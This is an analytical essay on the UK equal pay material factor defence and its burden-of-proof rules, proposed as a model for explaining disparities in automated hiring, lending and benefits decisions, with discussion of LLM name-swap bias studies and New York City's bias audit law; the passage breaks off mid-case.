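# The UK equal pay "material factor" defence as a model for justifying disparities in automated decisions

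## How the material factor defence works in a pay claim

In United Kingdom equal pay law, an employer can use the material factor defence once a woman has shown that she does equal work to a man and that he earns more. The law then presumes that the difference is due to sex, and the employer must either rebut the presumption or pay her the same. To rebut it, the employer must prove what caused the difference, such as a scarce skill or a harder set of contracts, and that this cause, the material factor, is not a proxy for sex. If the factor puts women as a group at a disadvantage, the employer must also justify relying on it. A man who earns less than a woman for equal work can bring the same claim.

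These rules are unusual because they put the burden of proof (the duty to prove a point or lose it) on the employer once a woman shows that she is paid less than a man for equal work. Someone who alleges discrimination normally has to produce some evidence of it, but she does not, because the employer set the salaries and is the one who can explain them. Software that sifts job applicants, decides on credit or checks benefit claims raises a similar difficulty. A rejected applicant can see the outcome, and sometimes a pattern of outcomes, but not the reasons, because other people built and run the system. Whether the pay rules offer a usable model for such cases depends on their details, which are less generous to claimants than a short description suggests.

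### The statutes

Parliament first gave women in Great Britain a right to equal pay in the Equal Pay Act 1970. The *Equality Act 2010*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, replaced that Act and restates its rights in different words. The drafters chose to keep equal pay separate from the general law of discrimination. Lord Justice Underhill said in the Court of Appeal's *McNeil & Ors v Revenue And Customs* (2019) that this choice "has left the law unsatisfactorily complicated".

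Northern Ireland has its own statute, the *Equal Pay Act (Northern Ireland) 1970*, which is still in force. ICLR's copy includes changes up to 10 January 2026, and the business guidance *Equal pay law and employer best practice* lists the Act as one of three statutes on sex discrimination in pay there. The Act keeps the older wording, under which the employer must prove that a variation in pay is "genuinely due to a material factor which is not the difference of sex".

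Three sections of the 2010 Act are central to a pay claim. Section 65 defines equal work and gives a woman three ways to show that her work is equal to a man's. First, her work may be like his, meaning the same or broadly similar, with no difference of practical importance. Second, a job evaluation study, in which an employer scores its jobs by the demands they make, may have given the two jobs equal value. Third, the jobs may make equal demands in effort, skill and decision-making, even though they are not alike and no study has rated them as equivalent. This third route lets a woman compare herself with a man in a different occupation.

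Section 66 adds a sex equality clause to every employment contract that lacks one. The clause applies to each term separately. If a woman's salary term is less favourable than her male comparator's, hers changes to match his. If he has a bonus term and she has none, she gets one.

Under section 69, the equality clause has no effect on a difference in terms if the employer shows that the difference is because of a material factor, and that relying on the factor does not treat the woman less favourably because of her sex. If the factor puts women doing equal work at a "particular disadvantage" compared with men doing equal work, the employer must also show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, which lawyers call justification. The European Court of Justice has held that a particular disadvantage need not be serious or obvious, but it must fall on the group in question.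 Section 69 always treats the long-term reduction of inequality between men's and women's terms of work as a legitimate aim.

### One comparator, not an average

People often confuse equal pay claims with complaints about an organisation's gender pay gap, which is the difference between the average pay of its men and women. Large employers in Great Britain must publish their gap every year, a duty that the guidance *Prevent discrimination and value diversity* describes separately from equal pay claims. A company that pays men and women the same in every job can still have a wide gap if men hold most of its senior posts. A company can also underpay an individual woman without having a gap.

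The claim begins with one woman and a comparator, a man doing equal work on better terms. He must be a valid comparator under section 79, which ordinarily means that he works for the same employer or an associated one. In the Court of Appeal's *Walker v Co-operative Group Ltd* (2020), Lord Justice Males called proof of equal work the "essential starting point". Until the claimant proves it, the equality clause has no effect and the employer does not need a defence. Once she does, a single better-paid man is enough for a prima facie case, one strong enough to require an answer.

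Employers audit the average pay of men and women, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission has advised them to look into any difference of 5% or more, or of 3% or more where a pattern favours one sex. In *McNeil* the Court of Appeal warned tribunals against treating those figures as legal thresholds. A difference above or below them may be lawful or unlawful, depending on its cause.

### What the employer has to prove

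The classic account of the employer's task comes from Lord Nicholls in *Glasgow City Council and Others v Marshall and Others* (2000), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Instructors in Scottish special schools, most of them women, did broadly the same work as qualified teachers but earned less. The two groups' pay scales came from separate negotiations. Seven women and one man brought the claims (Barnett, 2000).

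Lord Nicholls set four requirements. First, the employer's explanation must be genuine, "and not a sham or pretence". Second, it must be the actual cause of the lower pay. Third, the reason must not be "the difference of sex", which he read as covering both direct discrimination, where a woman is paid less because of her sex, and indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule works against women. Fourth, the factor must be a material difference, meaning a significant and relevant one, between the woman's case and the man's. Under the 1970 Act, the fourth requirement was optional in equal value claims, where the factor "may be" such a difference, and Northern Ireland still has that wording. Section 69(6) now makes the requirement compulsory for every claim in Great Britain.

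The instructors lost because Lord Nicholls read "material" to mean that the factor caused the difference in pay, not that it justified the difference. An employer who has proved the absence of sex discrimination is "under no obligation to prove a 'good' reason for the pay disparity". The argument for this reading, as Barnett set it out, is that the Act would otherwise apply whenever two mixed groups earned different pay for work of equal value. In *Marshall* itself, male and female instructors would both have won claims of sex discrimination, which would be a strange result. This argument is hard to answer when the statute is about sex, but the reading lets an employer pay a woman less for a foolish or embarrassing reason, so long as the reason is real and has nothing to do with sex.

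Samantha Walker, the head of human resources at the Co-operative Group, lost her claim on this ground. In early 2014, with the group close to financial collapse, its remuneration committee set her salary at £400,000, soon raised to £425,000. It set the salary of Nick Folland, the chief external affairs officer, at £550,000. The employment tribunal accepted that Folland's role was vital to the rescue, that he had more executive experience and that he might otherwise leave. A year later the rescue phase was over and a job evaluation study scored Walker's job slightly above his. The tribunal decided that by then the old reasons were "historical" and found for her. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal had asked the wrong question, because the old reasons still explained why Folland earned more, whether or not they still justified it.

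However, the defence can fail if the original cause of a pay difference no longer applies. In an earlier case, *Benveniste v University of Southampton*, the university had hired a lecturer at a reduced salary because of a budget squeeze. The defence failed because her pay stayed low after the squeeze ended. The two cases are more alike than their outcomes suggest, since Lord Justice Males accepted that by 2015 the reasons for Folland's salary had lost much of their force.

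### Who proves what, and in what order

Lord Nicholls wrote as though the employer had to disprove every form of sex discrimination, at least once there was some evidence of it. The 2010 Act divides the burden of proof more finely, and the Court of Appeal set out the order of the steps in *McNeil*.

| Point to prove | Who must prove it | If the proof falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant and a better-paid comparator do equal work | Claimant | The claim fails |
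| An identified factor caused the difference and is not direct sex discrimination | Employer | The claimant gets the comparator's terms |
| The factor puts her, and other women doing equal work, at a particular disadvantage | Claimant | The defence succeeds and the employer need justify nothing |
| Relying on the factor is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Employer | The claimant gets the comparator's terms |

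In an equal pay claim, the burden of proof first shifts to the employer, then returns to the claimant, who must show group disadvantage. It shifts back to the employer only if she succeeds.

The women in *McNeil* did not. They worked in two senior grades at HM Revenue and Customs, each with a pay band spanning about £10,000 or slightly more, and both sides agreed that their work was rated as equivalent to the men's in the same grade. The material factor was length of service. More women had joined these grades in recent years, so more of them sat low in the bands. In London in 2014, 44% of the women in the higher grade were in the lowest quarter of the band, compared with 26.5% of the men. The claimants said this clustering proved a particular disadvantage.

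Lord Justice Underhill disagreed and gave a hypothetical example. In it, 55 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men earn £50,000, while the other 45 women earn £80,000 and the other 55 men earn £70,000. More women than men earn the lowest salary, yet the average is £63,500 for women and £61,000 for men. He concluded that when pay runs along a continuous scale, with no single benefit that people either have or lack, the comparison has to use the average of what people actually earn. At HMRC, the gap in average pay across London and the rest of the country combined had never exceeded 1.9% in the higher grade or 2.3% in the lower.

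The claim failed because the claimants had said years earlier that they were not relying on average pay, and the court would not let them change their case on appeal. The small size of the gap was not the reason. HMRC's own barrister accepted that a gap under 3% could be enough if length of service had clearly produced it. Averages can therefore matter in an equal pay claim, but only after the employer has named its factor, and the average covers only people who do equal work and to whom the factor applies.

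### Perkins v Marston

All of these steps came up in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *A Perkins v Marston (Holdings) Limited* (2025). The Employment Appeal Tribunal hears appeals on points of law from employment tribunals, where equal pay claims usually start. Mrs Perkins joined a debt enforcement firm in 2005, and Marston later bought it. Her final role was Head of Enforcement for local taxation, running an office-based team that agreed payment plans with people who owed council tax and similar debts, and passed persistent defaulters on to visiting officers. Her three comparators were divisional enforcement directors on Marston's national contracts, which served clients such as the courts service. Each director was responsible for about 100 self-employed enforcement agents, who call on debtors at home and are paid on commission.

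The original tribunal's reasons, in the Employment Tribunals' *Mrs A Perkins v Marston (Holdings) Limited*, include the salary history. In June 2016 Perkins earned £35,000, two of the men earned about £61,000 each and the third earned £77,266. By December 2021 she earned £51,500 and each of the men earned £91,800, a difference of £40,300. Her job was analytical in 2016, with nobody to manage, but it had grown a good deal by 2021.

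The tribunal considered the defence first, at a four-day hearing in October 2023. It assumed for that purpose that the jobs were of equal value, and nobody has decided whether they were.

Marston gave seven explanations. The tribunal rejected four (certification requirements, management and coaching experience, client relationships and travel) and accepted three. The first, "competition and expectation", was the greater pressure of the national contracts, which set targets for full payment within 90 days or 12 months, while local authorities tolerated collection over as long as three years. The second was the directors' ability to retain enforcement agents, who often moved between rival firms. The third and most influential was market forces. David Burton, who set the directors' pay, testified that one director told him in 2019 that a competitor was offering that director and a colleague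 about £50,000 more. Burton raised salaries to £90,000 to keep them.

Marston had almost no paperwork for any of this, and the tribunal found its pay-setting opaque but still believed Burton. On appeal, Perkins argued that Burton's evidence was not "cogent and particularised" enough, a phrase from *BMC Software v Shaikh*. The appeal judge, Andrew Burns KC, held that the phrase sets no higher standard than the ordinary one, and he upheld all three findings.

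One of those findings is odd. The tribunal thought the national contracts relevant to pay because they demanded more skill, effort and decision-making, but these are the same measures used under section 65 to decide whether two jobs are of equal value. If the jobs were equal on those measures, as the tribunal was assuming, it is hard to see how a difference in them could explain the difference in pay. The parties had put that question to the tribunal in their list of issues. The appeal judgment reproduces it but does not discuss it.

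The tribunal found no direct discrimination. Most of the directors had previously been regional managers, and until 2017 the highest-paid regional manager had been a woman.

Perkins tried to show group disadvantage in two ways. She first asked the tribunal to infer it from the numbers, since the directors were all men and the only person in her role was a woman. The tribunal refused because there were only four directors and nobody knew how many other people at the company did work equal to hers. She did not appeal against that refusal.

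Her other argument was about recruitment. Burton chose his managers only from successful enforcement agents, and about 90% of enforcement agents were men. The tribunal agreed that this background lay behind both market forces and retention, because it limited the supply of candidates and made the directors worth poaching. Nobody suggested that the pressure of the national contracts worked against women. The tribunal then assumed that few women became agents because the prospect of physical confrontation put them off. It observed that Perkins had never been put off, because the job had never occurred to her, and concluded that she did not share the disadvantage. On that reasoning, Marston had nothing to justify, and it won.

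The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was a mistake of law. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Essop*, it is enough that a factor disadvantages a group, whatever the reason. The employment tribunal should have asked whether Perkins, who had never been an agent, faced the same disadvantage as women generally, given that nine in ten agents were men.

Marston also argued that a claimant should have to point to actual female colleagues, because section 69 refers to "persons of the same sex doing work equal to A's". Burns rejected this because it would prevent any woman without such colleagues from claiming. That seems right given the section's purpose, but it leaves some doubt about whom to count. The judgment refers at one point to Perkins and the handful of managers, which is the kind of pool *McNeil* requires, and at another to the hundreds of agents from whom the managers came.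 It does not settle which group should be decisive.

**Justification.** The tribunal had added that if Marston had needed to justify the two factors, it would have failed, because it could have recruited from a wider pool and Perkins herself had the necessary skills without ever having been an agent. Marston cross-appealed on this point and won, because Burns found the tribunal's reasoning inadequate. The tribunal had not considered whether dropping the requirement would have brought in more applicants, or what would have happened to the salaries, even though it had found that lower pay risked losing the directors to competitors. It had also ignored the loss of certified agents for the visits that managers still sometimes made. Finally, it had objected to "such a large gap" without working out how much of the £40,300 needed justifying. Some of the gap was due to the pressure of the national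 contracts, which needed no justification.

Two of the judgment's rulings are in some tension. Burns upheld the complaint that the tribunal had failed to analyse which part of the gap was disproportionate, but dismissed a separate complaint that it should have determined the size of the gap first. *Equal pay success in the EAT*, a note from Cloisters, the chambers of Perkins's barrister, cautiously concludes that failing to put a precise figure on the gap is "not necessarily an error of law".

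He asked a fresh tribunal to decide whether market forces and retention were tainted by sex or put Perkins at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether relying on them was proportionate. Even if Marston fails on both questions, Perkins still has to prove equal value, and Marston can still rely on the national contracts for whatever share of the pay difference they explain. No one has measured that share. The original tribunal did say that if the contracts had been the only factor, Perkins would have succeeded in part, because they did not explain the whole difference. In *Walker*, by contrast, Folland's greater experience was "enough on its own" for the defence, and the judges did not ask how much of his salary it accounted for.

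### The general rules, outside pay

Section 69 applies only to the terms on which people work, and only to differences between the sexes. An applicant turned down for a job has no contract for an equality clause to alter, and neither does someone refused a loan. Their claims fall under the general provisions of the *Equality Act 2010*, which forbid discrimination by employers in hiring, by providers of services to the public, and by public bodies exercising their functions. Indirect discrimination under section 19 can be justified, but direct discrimination under section 13 can be justified only if it is based on age.

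Section 19 covers eight protected characteristics, among them sex, race, age and disability. It applies to any "provision, criterion or practice", the Act's broad phrase for a rule or way of doing things. The claimant must show that the practice puts both her and people who share her characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The other side must then show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This test is very close to the last two rows of the table above, and in *McNeil* the Court of Appeal said that a "factor" in section 69 has to be read as the same kind of thing as a practice in section 19. Since January 2024, a new section 19A has extended the protection to people outside the disadvantaged group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage.

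The first two rows have no such counterpart. In a pay claim, the employer must explain the difference once the claimant shows that she does equal work to one better-paid man. In other claims, she relies on section 136. She must first prove facts from which a court could decide, in the absence of any other explanation, that discrimination took place. The court must then find that it did unless the other side shows otherwise. So she needs evidence that points towards discrimination before the other side has to explain its decision, and a single applicant who fared better will not usually be enough.

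Walker's other claims against the Co-op show that the burden of proof matters when the evidence does not settle the question. She had received a poor appraisal for 2015, and the tribunal found that two male colleagues had arguably received gentler ones. That moved the burden to the employer, which could not show that sex had played no part, so she won the point. She also claimed that her dismissal was discriminatory. The tribunal was satisfied on the evidence that the real reason was a reorganisation, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the burden of proof therefore made no difference.

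### Terms for automated systems

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or decides about people, either alone or as advice to a human. Many such systems use a model, which is a rule that a computer has derived from past cases. A lender, for example, might use a model derived from records of its past borrowers. The model's features are the information it uses about each person, such as income, years at the same address and missed payments. Its target is the outcome it learns to predict, here whether the borrower defaulted. The model combines each new applicant's features into a score that estimates the risk of default, and the lender chooses a threshold, the score that separates refusals from approvals.

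A disparity between groups can enter through a model's features, its target or its decision threshold. If employers had always hired from one trade, as Burton did, a model trained on their decisions might well use experience in that trade as a feature. The target matters as much, because a hiring model trained to predict recruiters' approval will favour the kind of candidate recruiters have liked, who may not be the kind who does the job well. And two lenders that use identical scores but different thresholds can have quite different gaps between men's and women's approval rates.

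The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to decide about people. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both, while an employer that buys a screening tool from a software company is only the deployer. At Marston, the man who set the directors' pay could give evidence explaining it. With a bought system, the people who chose the features and the target may work for a different company from the manager who set the threshold.

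## What must be shown before an explanation is owed

A woman claiming equal pay can shift the burden of proof to her employer by pointing to a single better-paid man, because she has already shown that their jobs are equal. That rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, that his job is harder. A rejected job applicant has no equivalent finding that she was as good as the candidates who got through, and their relative merit is what applicant-ranking software is meant to estimate.

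### How a tribunal decides that two jobs are of equal value

Equal value, the third route to equal work, has its own procedure, with up to three hearings. Schedule 2 to the Employment Tribunal Procedure Rules 2024 now governs it, replacing rules from 2013, according to the *Harcus Claimants Skeleton Argument* (2026), a written argument for the claimants in an equal value case.

At the first hearing, the tribunal decides whether it needs a report from an independent expert, drawn from a panel. At the second hearing, it settles any dispute about what the two jobs involve. The expert then compares the demands of the jobs, using only facts that the parties have agreed or the tribunal has found. At the third hearing, the tribunal considers the report but must decide for itself whether the jobs are of equal value, as a Tesco judgment on the National Archives website explains. In Northern Ireland,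 *The Industrial Tribunals (Equal Value) Rules of Procedure 2020* (2020) require the tribunal to admit the report unless it departs from the established facts. If the tribunal rejects the report, it can decide the question alone or commission another report.

All this can take years. More than 47,000 people have brought equal pay claims against the supermarket Tesco, starting in 2018, and no tribunal had decided any of them when Employment Cases Update's summary of *Tesco v Element and others* (2025) appeared. The second-stage hearing in that appeal covered three job roles, with six sample claimants and eight comparators. The third-stage hearing for the first of three batches is due in 2027, according to another Tesco judgment from the National Archives.

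Because of such delays, tribunals do not always settle equal value first. The plan in the Tesco litigation was to decide equal value and then, only if necessary, the material factor defence. *Tesco Stores Limited v K Element & Ors*, also from the National Archives, records that by March 2024 the delays had led to a hearing on whether to take the defence first. The tribunal in *Perkins* took the defence first and assumed that the jobs were equal. An employer may therefore have to explain a pay difference before a tribunal has made the finding on which the presumption depends, although the claimant still cannot win without that finding.

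The finding also concerns only the jobs, not the people who do them. Samantha Walker did not have to prove that she was as experienced as Nick Folland. His experience came up only in the Co-op's defence. A fair equivalent for automated decisions would not require a rejected applicant to prove that she matched the successful ones in every respect, since the pay rules leave it to the employer to show many of the differences.

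### What could take the place of equal work

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company for the same kind of job, and its screening model selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interview. The nearest equivalent to equal work might be that two people applied for the same job and both met its published minimum requirements. The company would then have to explain why it preferred one to the other.

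Two people doing equal work would ordinarily expect equal pay, so a difference between them calls for a reason. A single comparator proves almost nothing when a company has 500 interviews to offer and 2,000 eligible applicants, because it has to reject most of them. If it selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, each of the 800 rejected women can name 300 selected men, which makes 240,000 pairs. The 700 rejected men can each name 200 selected women, which makes another 140,000.

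A closer comparison needs a measure of how good the candidates were that comes from outside the system under test, as the independent expert's report does in an equal pay claim. The model's own score is unsuitable because, if the company interviews everyone above one threshold, a man and a woman with the same score always get the same result, however unfairly the model scored them. Past recruiters' approval is little better if the model learned from it.

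A panel of assessors could mark a sample of job applications against written criteria, without seeing names. This is the closest equivalent to the expert, although the assessors may share the recruiters' preferences. Performance in the job would be better evidence, but the company can observe it only in the people it hires. Repayment of a loan is a fairly objective outcome, but lenders likewise cannot observe it for the applicants they refused.

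Of the three settings, benefits come closest to having a standard of equality that does not depend on the model, because the law defines who is entitled to a benefit. Officials could fully check a random sample of claims and identify equally entitled people whom the system treated differently.

### What the selection figures prove

A law requiring deployers to explain disparities could use any of several triggers. In the table below, M and W are the selection rates of men and women, m and w are the numbers of each who applied, and P is the overall selection rate, which is 25% in the example.

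| Possible trigger | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | M − W | 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points |
| Impact ratio | W ÷ M | 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67 |
| Statistical significance | (M − W) ÷ √[P(1 − P)(1/m + 1/w)] | 0.10 ÷ 0.0194 = 5.2 standard errors |
| Parity among similarly qualified people | M − W, counting only people with similar qualifications | Unknown without an outside measure of qualifications |
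| Paired test | (b − c) ÷ N, where b is the number of pairs in which only the man's version succeeds, c the number in which only the woman's does, and N the number of all pairs | Unknown until someone runs the test |

The difference in selection rates shows how large the disparity is. If the company had selected women at the same rate as men, 100 more women would have had interviews.

The impact ratio is the usual measure in the United States. Under a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection procedure works against a group. The ratio of 0.67 in the example is well below 0.8. However, the guideline is not the legal test of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law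 has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

The four-fifths test is also much more sensitive to a given percentage-point gap in selection rates when few people succeed, as in most hiring, than when most do. If a lender approves 90% of men and 80% of women, the difference is again 10 percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.89, so the lender passes the test even though it refuses women twice as often as men.

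The third measure expresses the gap in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. If selection had nothing to do with sex, a gap of 5.2 standard errors in either direction would arise about once in four million trials. Statisticians conventionally treat a gap of about two standard errors or more as unlikely to be due to chance. The result depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. If ten men and ten women had applied, and the company had selected three of the men and two of the women, the impact ratio would still be 0.67 but the gap would be only half a standard error. With 100,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 30% and 29%, the gap would be 4.9 standard errors but the ratio would be 0.97, a difference that seems too small to justify a legal claim. A sensible trigger would therefore require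 a gap that is both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance.

The example passes both tests because this process selected women less often than men and chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. That is useful evidence of group disadvantage in an indirect discrimination claim under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, and statistics serve a similar purpose in pay claims under section 69(2). The evidence does not show that the model's output depended on anyone's sex, or that any particular woman would otherwise have had an interview.

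The selection figures resemble an organisation's gender pay gap more than an equal pay comparison, because the impact ratio ignores qualifications just as published pay gap figures ignore the kind of work people do. *Discrimination law and pay systems* (Newman and Mulkearn, 2018) points out this limitation of the pay gap figures.

Two different situations could produce the same totals. In one, 600 of the men and 400 of the women are well qualified, and the company selects half of each group. In the other, 500 of each are well qualified, and it selects 300 of those men (60%) and 200 of those women (40%). Parity among similarly qualified people holds in the first case and fails by 20 percentage points in the second. This measure comes closest to the idea of equal work, provided the definition of "well qualified" is sound. If the definition disadvantages women for no good reason, parity proves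 very little.

### Paired tests of hiring models

In a paired test, the tester invents two equal candidates instead of having to find real ones. The tester writes one application, makes a second version that differs only in a name or other marker of identity, and submits both. Researchers have long sent such applications to human employers, and they now run the same experiment on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

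Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real US job postings. For each posting they built four pairs of candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model assessed the candidates in all 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each should go on to a phone screen.

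The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, and treated the two alike in all the others. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. To rule out chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different outcomes:

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance cannot plausibly explain this result.

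Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. One of the later models, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant racial or gender gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also reports higher scores for female names overall across five models in a Japanese setting, although the effect was not significant for one model.

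Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in favour of men in the salaries that models estimated from résumés. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills identical. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

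The two results could both be true, because a model could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them. The studies also differ in an important way, because Keita and colleagues changed the wording of the résumés along with the names, so that a man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead" where a woman was "empathetic" and a "people manager". They then separated the two effects by swapping names and wording independently on 300 résumés, using four of the models. The masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

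Whether this is bias depends on what a phrase like "technical lead" means. If it describes a skill, the two versions were not equally qualified, and it was legitimate for the model to distinguish between them. If men and women tend to use different words for the same work, the wording is a proxy for sex and should be treated the same way as the name. Someone would have to settle this before counting any pairs, much as a tribunal settles the facts about two jobs before the expert compares them.

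The details of the setup can also change the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. The resulting gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports another experiment, which added résumés with no name. One model scored both the male and the female version of a weak résumé lower than the nameless one, a difference that would be easy to miss in an ordinary comparison of men with women. Because results vary this much, nobody can safely presume which group a given hiring model favours. A useful test has to run on the system the employer uses, with its real prompts and documents.

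A paired test is the best substitute for the single comparator among the possible triggers. The tester creates two candidates who differ only in a marker of identity, so if the model consistently accepts one and rejects the other, the marker is the reason. That is strong evidence of direct discrimination, and it seems reasonable to demand an explanation based on it, although few applicants have the access needed to run such a test.

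A name-swap test that finds no effect proves much less than one that finds an effect. The company in the example could swap the names on all 2,000 applications, find that no decision changed, and still have selected 300 men and 200 women. A feature such as an unbroken employment record would be the same in both versions of each application, so the test would not detect that it disadvantaged women. Even a name effect as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's 1.92 points would leave most of the ten-point gap unexplained.

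### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* already requires employers to publish some of these figures. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

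The audit measures impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Few employers interview half their applicants, so a scoring rate can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose half the men and half the women in the example scored above the median, but the company interviewed only the top 200, of whom 140 were men. The audit would show an impact ratio of 1.00, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.43.

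In the worked example in the city's rules, only Native American or Alaska Native women have an impact ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The group makes up less than 1% of the sample, and the rules let auditors leave out any category below 2%, so a real audit could have omitted this ratio.

The law does not set a minimum impact ratio or require an employer to explain a low one. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure and gives the required notices. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Candidates keep their ordinary right to sue, and a published audit might help one of them start a claim. However, the local law does not shift the burden of proof.

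Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

Missing data make even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues tested the possible effect by assuming that everyone in the unknown category belonged to one group, then calculating that group's selection rate as if the tool had rejected them all and as if it had selected them all. In the invented example, another 200 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's selection rate anywhere between 200 ÷ 1,200 and 400 ÷ 1,200. Against the men's 30%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.56 or as high as 1.11. On this extreme assumption,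 the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The data auditors did have were not always informative either. The rules allow several employers that use the same tool to pool their records, so a company can publish an audit with little or no data about its own applicants. Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real records, which happened in 16% of the reports. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contained no information about the tool.

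Many employers seem not to have published anything. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. An earlier search by Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found just 13 audit reports. A missing audit does not prove a breach, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and outsiders cannot easily check.

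The city did little checking of its own in the first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". When auditors made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

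The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's current priorities. Stricter enforcement should lead to more audits and fewer errors in them. But a rejected candidate still would not learn why the tool selected fewer people like her, because the law does not require anyone to find out.

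## Proving that the stated reason produced the difference

Equal pay law does make someone find out, because the employer has to prove what actually caused the difference in pay.

### What "merit" meant at BMC

Ms Shaikh worked in sales for the UK subsidiary of BMC, an American software company. In July 2013 her basic salary was £60,000. One male colleague, Mr A, had reached £75,000 by 2010, and another, Mr B, earned between £60,000 and £68,000 after 2010. BMC conceded that the three did like work, so the case depended on its explanations for the difference in pay, which were Mr A's promotion, the salary it had needed to pay to recruit Mr B, and merit rises.

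The Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *BMC Software Ltd v Shaikh* (2017) describes the employer's evidence at the original hearing. BMC dated Mr A's promotion to September 2008, but its records showed no pay rise at that time. It could not say when Mr B had joined. The records for Shaikh, Mr A and Mr B used the word "merit" for nine pay rises, two of them Shaikh's, and no witness could explain what the word had meant for any of them. The tribunal thought it might only be a label for a rise given to someone "who was thought to deserve it".

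Shaikh won, although the tribunal found no evidence that BMC had graded her less favourably than men. BMC objected that the tribunal had punished it for having an untidy pay system, which is not unlawful. The appeal tribunal found no error of law but wanted fuller reasons. The Court of Appeal held that the original reasons were adequate and restored the decision in her favour. *Equal pay* (MacPhail, 2019), a note by Shaikh's barrister, quotes the central passage. An employer that relies on merit or market forces must "explain with particularity what those factors mean", and show how it measured them and what bearing they have on the case. BMC's reasons might have been legitimate, but nobody could tell whether they had actually produced the difference in pay.

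The BBC lost to the presenter Samira Ahmed in much the same way. It paid her £440 an episode for *Newswatch* and paid Jeremy Vine £3,000 an episode for *Points of View*, a similar programme. According to *Equal pay* (Mayberry, 2020), the BBC called no witnesses who had set either fee and relied partly on a Wikipedia entry to prove that Vine was famous. It also cited audience surveys from 2010 and later, although it had set his fee in 2008. The tribunal refused to accept speculation from "witnesses who had no involvement in setting those rates of pay".

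### Cause without a decision-maker

However, an employer does not always have to call the person who set the pay as a witness. Lynne Edgar had been a corporate affairs officer at Scottish Water since 2017 and was earning £30,605 when the company hired a man with the same job title at £36,500 in August 2021. Both had recently applied for a more senior post. He scored 23 at interview, one point behind the winner, and she scored 13. Georgie Reid, who managed the team, thought it "a no brainer to get band B talent for a band C salary". She calculated his salary from his previous pay, and Alan Thomson, the head of corporate relations, approved it.

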